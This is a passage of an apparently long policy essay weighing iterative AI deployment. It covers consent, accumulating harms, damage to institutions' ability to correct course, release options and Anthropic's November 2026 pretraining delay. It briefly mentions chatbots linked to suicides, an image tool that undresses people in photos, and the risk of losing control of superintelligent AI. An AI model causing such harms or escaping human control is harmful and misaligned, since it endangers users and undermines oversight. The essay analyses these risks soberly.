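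Defenders of early release can answer that people also die when a useful system is withheld. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. Suppose a driving system would save 1,000 people a year and kill 100 others. Delaying it for a year would lead to a net 900 more deaths, and the people who died because of the delay would not have agreed to it either.

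This is a good reply for medicines and safer cars but a poor one for Grok's image feature, because withholding a tool that undresses people in photographs would not have caused any deaths. It also doesn't excuse harm that a company could have avoided cheaply. Uber, for example, could have kept a second employee in each test car without giving up any of the benefits of automated driving.

The reply also shifts the justification from learning to usefulness, which would be a good reason to release a system even if the developer learned nothing. The reply doesn't justify exposing strangers to a system of little use so that the developer can learn from it. The lack of consent therefore doesn't rule out iterative deployment, but it does mean companies should take cheap precautions first and compensate the people they harm.

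### Small harms that add up

One release may do little permanent harm, but companies release new models every few weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people who focus on catastrophes and identifiable incidents can overlook harm that builds up through daily use. It calls for long-term studies to find out whether repeated use of AI is harmful, rather than assuming that it is.

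Iterative deployment can still limit irreversible harm if fixes reduce the rate of harm. If the first release permanently harms 100 people and each later one harms 20% fewer than the one before, the total stays below 500 however many releases follow. This limit assumes that the number of users stays the same and that new releases have no new faults. The table shows what happens over ten releases if either assumption fails.

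| Assumption | People harmed by the first release | People harmed by the tenth | Total over ten releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes cut the rate by 20% each time | 100 | 13 | 446 |
| The same, but use grows by 50% each time | 100 | 516 | 2,596 |
| Use stays level, but every release adds a new fault as harmful as the first | 100 | 446 | 3,215 |

With use growing by 50%, each fix would have to cut the rate of harm by a third to keep total harm constant. Some fixes may do better. OpenAI says undesired responses about suicide fell by 65%. If the death rate fell in proportion, use could almost triple before deaths returned to their old level, but nobody has shown that it did.

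The last row may be closer to recent experience. Image editing and agents that work alone for hours both introduced kinds of failure that earlier chatbots could not produce, so a company can repair every fault it finds and still do more harm with each release.

Fixing a harm also requires someone to identify its cause. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts cars with social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users. If AI companions make people slightly lonelier over several years, there may be no single event that prompts a fix.

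Companies could learn with less harm by studying near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating them as evidence about the whole deployed system, not as isolated complaints. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules before the Tempe crash. If it had treated those violations as warnings about the system, it might have learned the same lesson without a death.

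### Harm to the means of correction

The harm done in learning from deployment is more serious when the people affected did not consent to it or when it accumulates. Harm that leaves people less able to notice or correct mistakes weakens the case for iterative deployment more, because that case depends on society still being able to change course.

Correcting a mistake usually takes reliable information, people who believe it, and a court or regulator with the power to act. AI can weaken all of these. Easily generated papers can overwhelm moderators, politicians can dismiss real recordings as fakes, and companies can lobby against the rules that would restrain them. In China, face recognition seems to have reduced the protests that might have made local governments reconsider using it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* points out that AI systems learn from the body of evidence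 they add to, so polluting that evidence can make later safety work harder.

Suppose institutions correct 90 of every 100 serious failures in time, and each of ten releases lowers that number by two. They will end up correcting 70, so the number left uncorrected will triple from 10 to 30, even if AI itself is no more dangerous than before.

The best reply is that institutions have adapted to earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan make this case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Worms did billions of dollars of damage across the early internet, but people kept their computers and learned to defend them with better updates, automated testing and rewards for reporting weaknesses. The US government restricted encryption software, but court rulings and executive action later removed those limits.

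They call this capacity to withstand and adapt to harm *resilience*, and prefer building it to restricting who can have powerful AI. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and support for the free press. Most of these would be useful whatever happens with AI.

Some evidence about AI's effects supports the case for iterative deployment by showing that people and institutions adapt. Readers of a German newspaper visited it more after a quiz showed them how hard fakes are to spot, and American states are suing AI companies under existing laws. But adaptation is easiest when the people who can fix a problem also suffer from it. Software makers had a reason to fix security flaws because they lost customers otherwise, whereas a government that uses cameras against its opponents has no similar reason to stop.

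Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that adaptation is automatic. They call the US government's work on resilience underwhelming and blame obstacles to policymaking that have accumulated over decades. As a counterexample, they cite terrorism after the invention of dynamite, which led to an expansion of FBI surveillance. Their earlier essay lists mass surveillance, loss of trust and concentration of power among the risks that matter more than catastrophe if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

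Wildavsky argued that the more we trust future generations to choose wisely, the less harm we need to prevent in advance and the more we can leave to repair. His reasoning implies that we need more prevention if a technology makes people less able to choose wisely.

The evidence that AI has already weakened a country's ability to correct its mistakes is strongest for China, where courts and the press were weak to begin with. In democracies, the surveys and lobbying records show strain but no clear case in which AI has kept a country from correcting a serious mistake, so the objection to iterative deployment is unproven there. But waiting for proof is a bad plan, because correction would already be harder by the time the proof arrived.

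### Lessons that may not carry over

Even if society stays able to correct itself, what it learns from weak systems may be of little use with strong ones. Suppose early releases cause 1,000 deaths, and their lessons would prevent 5,000 later deaths if they applied to stronger systems. The releases save lives in expectation only if the chance that the lessons apply is above 20%, and nobody knows what that chance is.

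In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on progress being smooth. In his view, GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 may all have been sudden changes of some kind, and the most important ones are still to come. Safety methods may then stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because greater ability could cause both.

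The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that uncertainty about extinction is a reason to wait. MIRI also objects that OpenAI's statement treats companies' own experience as the only meaningful evidence about alignment, meaning whether AI does what people intend.

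OpenAI's partial answer is to look for safety methods that improve as models do, such as using AI-written critiques to help people find flaws in a model's work. Some practical lessons should also last, since a company that has learned how to pause a model quickly and whom to tell about an incident can use that knowledge with a very different model. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social ones, but doubts that operating carefully will be enough later.

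The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a stranger argument, that safety measures can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from a greater height. It would be kinder to refuse her the chalk and let her break a few bones. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen.
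2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

"Failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the individual failures of weak systems described so far would count. On this view, repairing those weak systems could make an eventual failure more harmful, because each repair makes the next, more powerful system easier to build and sell, and developers reach more powerful systems before one fails.

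Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, those measures make every later climb worse too, and that human institutions may learn too slowly. This answer seems too quick, because learning is supposed to change the odds on later climbs. If a serious failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people, repairs that lower the chance of failure to 60% but raise the death toll to 15,000 reduce expected deaths to 9,000. If the repairs raise the death toll to 20,000, expected deaths rise to 12,000. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise.

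The three philosophers accept ordinary efforts to limit damage, as long as these don't speed up the development of more powerful AI. Mowshowitz says ChatGPT's launch set off a large increase in spending on AI. Early releases can therefore provide lessons while also speeding up development, which leaves less time to apply those lessons.

### How much each kind of release teaches

A developer can let a small group use a model on its servers, let everyone use it there, or publish the weights. These choices differ in what people can learn and in what they can still do after something goes wrong.

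| Release | What it can teach | Options after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Common failures, under close watch; little about rare harms or effects on society | Pause, repair or withdraw the model, with few people affected |
| Wide hosted access | Rare harms and some effects on society, if the company looks for them | The same, but dependent users may resist, and outputs they have saved remain |
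| Open weights | How the model works inside and how people can alter it; private use leaves no record | Close the official download and offer a better model; copies remain |

Developers can learn a great deal from limited access. OpenAI found new kinds of failure in its long-running model while only people inside the company were using it. For rarer harms, a rough rule is that if a harm affects one user in n, a developer needs 3n users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 people will probably reveal it.

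If the harm affects one user in a million, the trial needs 3 million people, about three of whom will be harmed. Those 3 million are a third of one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Releasing the same fault to all 900 million at once would harm about 900 people. The larger release would give clearer statistics, but the smaller one would already reveal the fault if someone was checking for harm.

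Wide release is more defensible when the harm appears only at scale, as with damage to public trust. Even then, the developer can increase access in steps. Mowshowitz writes that iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. Before each step, a developer could publish the results that would make it halt, which France's camera trial did not do.

Mowshowitz also argues that developers can move much faster with closed releases than with open ones, because closed releases give them better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI suggests that developers of very risky models could release tools the AI has developed and keep the AI itself private. It says developers who publish weights should consider how a malicious person could alter the model.

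Narayanan and Kapoor value open models more highly. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave everyone exposed to the same weaknesses and keep outside researchers from studying the models closely. They still recommend caution with open releases, which could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. In 2026 they added that restrictions create a delay of at most a few months, because open models are only months behind closed ones.

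A few months is enough for many useful tests, such as checking whether an image model makes sexual pictures of real people. Waiting until after these tests to publish the weights preserves most of the benefits of openness. Anything the developer learns after publishing them can improve only later models.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Developers can also delay training new models. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It said no incident had prompted the decision. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

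Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect on AI progress. Their model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, which they think is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

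The forecasters rate Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones more highly. If the company kept waiting 14 days per model while AI was speeding up its own development, they expect this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months.

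Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't independently confirm its forecasts. All of these numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself, which nobody has been able to test.

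Two or three days is also a poor measure of what the pause achieves. If thieves copied the weights of Anthropic's hosted model, it could become public, and nobody could then recall it. Six weeks of security work reduces that risk however fast the rest of the field moves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time for serious preventive controls. He also wanted the pace to be predictable and verifiable across the industry.

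The delay helps institutions much less. In July, Altman said that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Courts and legislatures adapt slowly. The jury verdict on the Key Largo crash came more than six years after the crash, and a six-week pause would hardly have helped.

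Slowing down has a downside for safety too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the risk of losing control of AI and finds that slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of ability, but also prolongs exposure to the current level. The same tradeoff applies to ordinary harms. If ChatGPT's next version would handle suicidal users better, delaying it leaves them with the current version for longer.

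### Which harms threaten the argument most

The harms that most threaten the argument for iterative deployment keep growing after their cause is fixed and make later lessons harder to learn or apply. The answers below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and several could change.

| Harm | Does it grow after the fix? | Does it impair later correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in automated driving | No, if the fix works and reaches every car | No, unless companies hide what happened |
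| Deaths after conversations with chatbots | No, if the fix works, which nobody has measured | Slightly, when confidential settlements hide evidence |
| Public copies of model weights | Yes, as people alter and share them | Partly: nobody can repair every copy, but outsiders can study the model |
| Spread of AI techniques | Yes | Slightly, by leaving less time to prepare defences |
| Personal data absorbed by models | Mainly if the weights are public | Little |
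| AI-generated text on the web | Yes, as people publish more | Possibly, by burying reliable information and overloading moderators |
| Damage to public trust | Unclear; the effects of single fakes seem to fade | Yes, if people stop believing true evidence |
| Early industry practices that become standard | Often, as competitors copy them | Sometimes, as when developers write their own safety reports |
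| Laws and corporate power | Possibly, as the industry grows | Yes, if companies can block new rules, though states still sue |
| State surveillance | Often, though some governments have cut back | Yes, most clearly where it suppresses protest |
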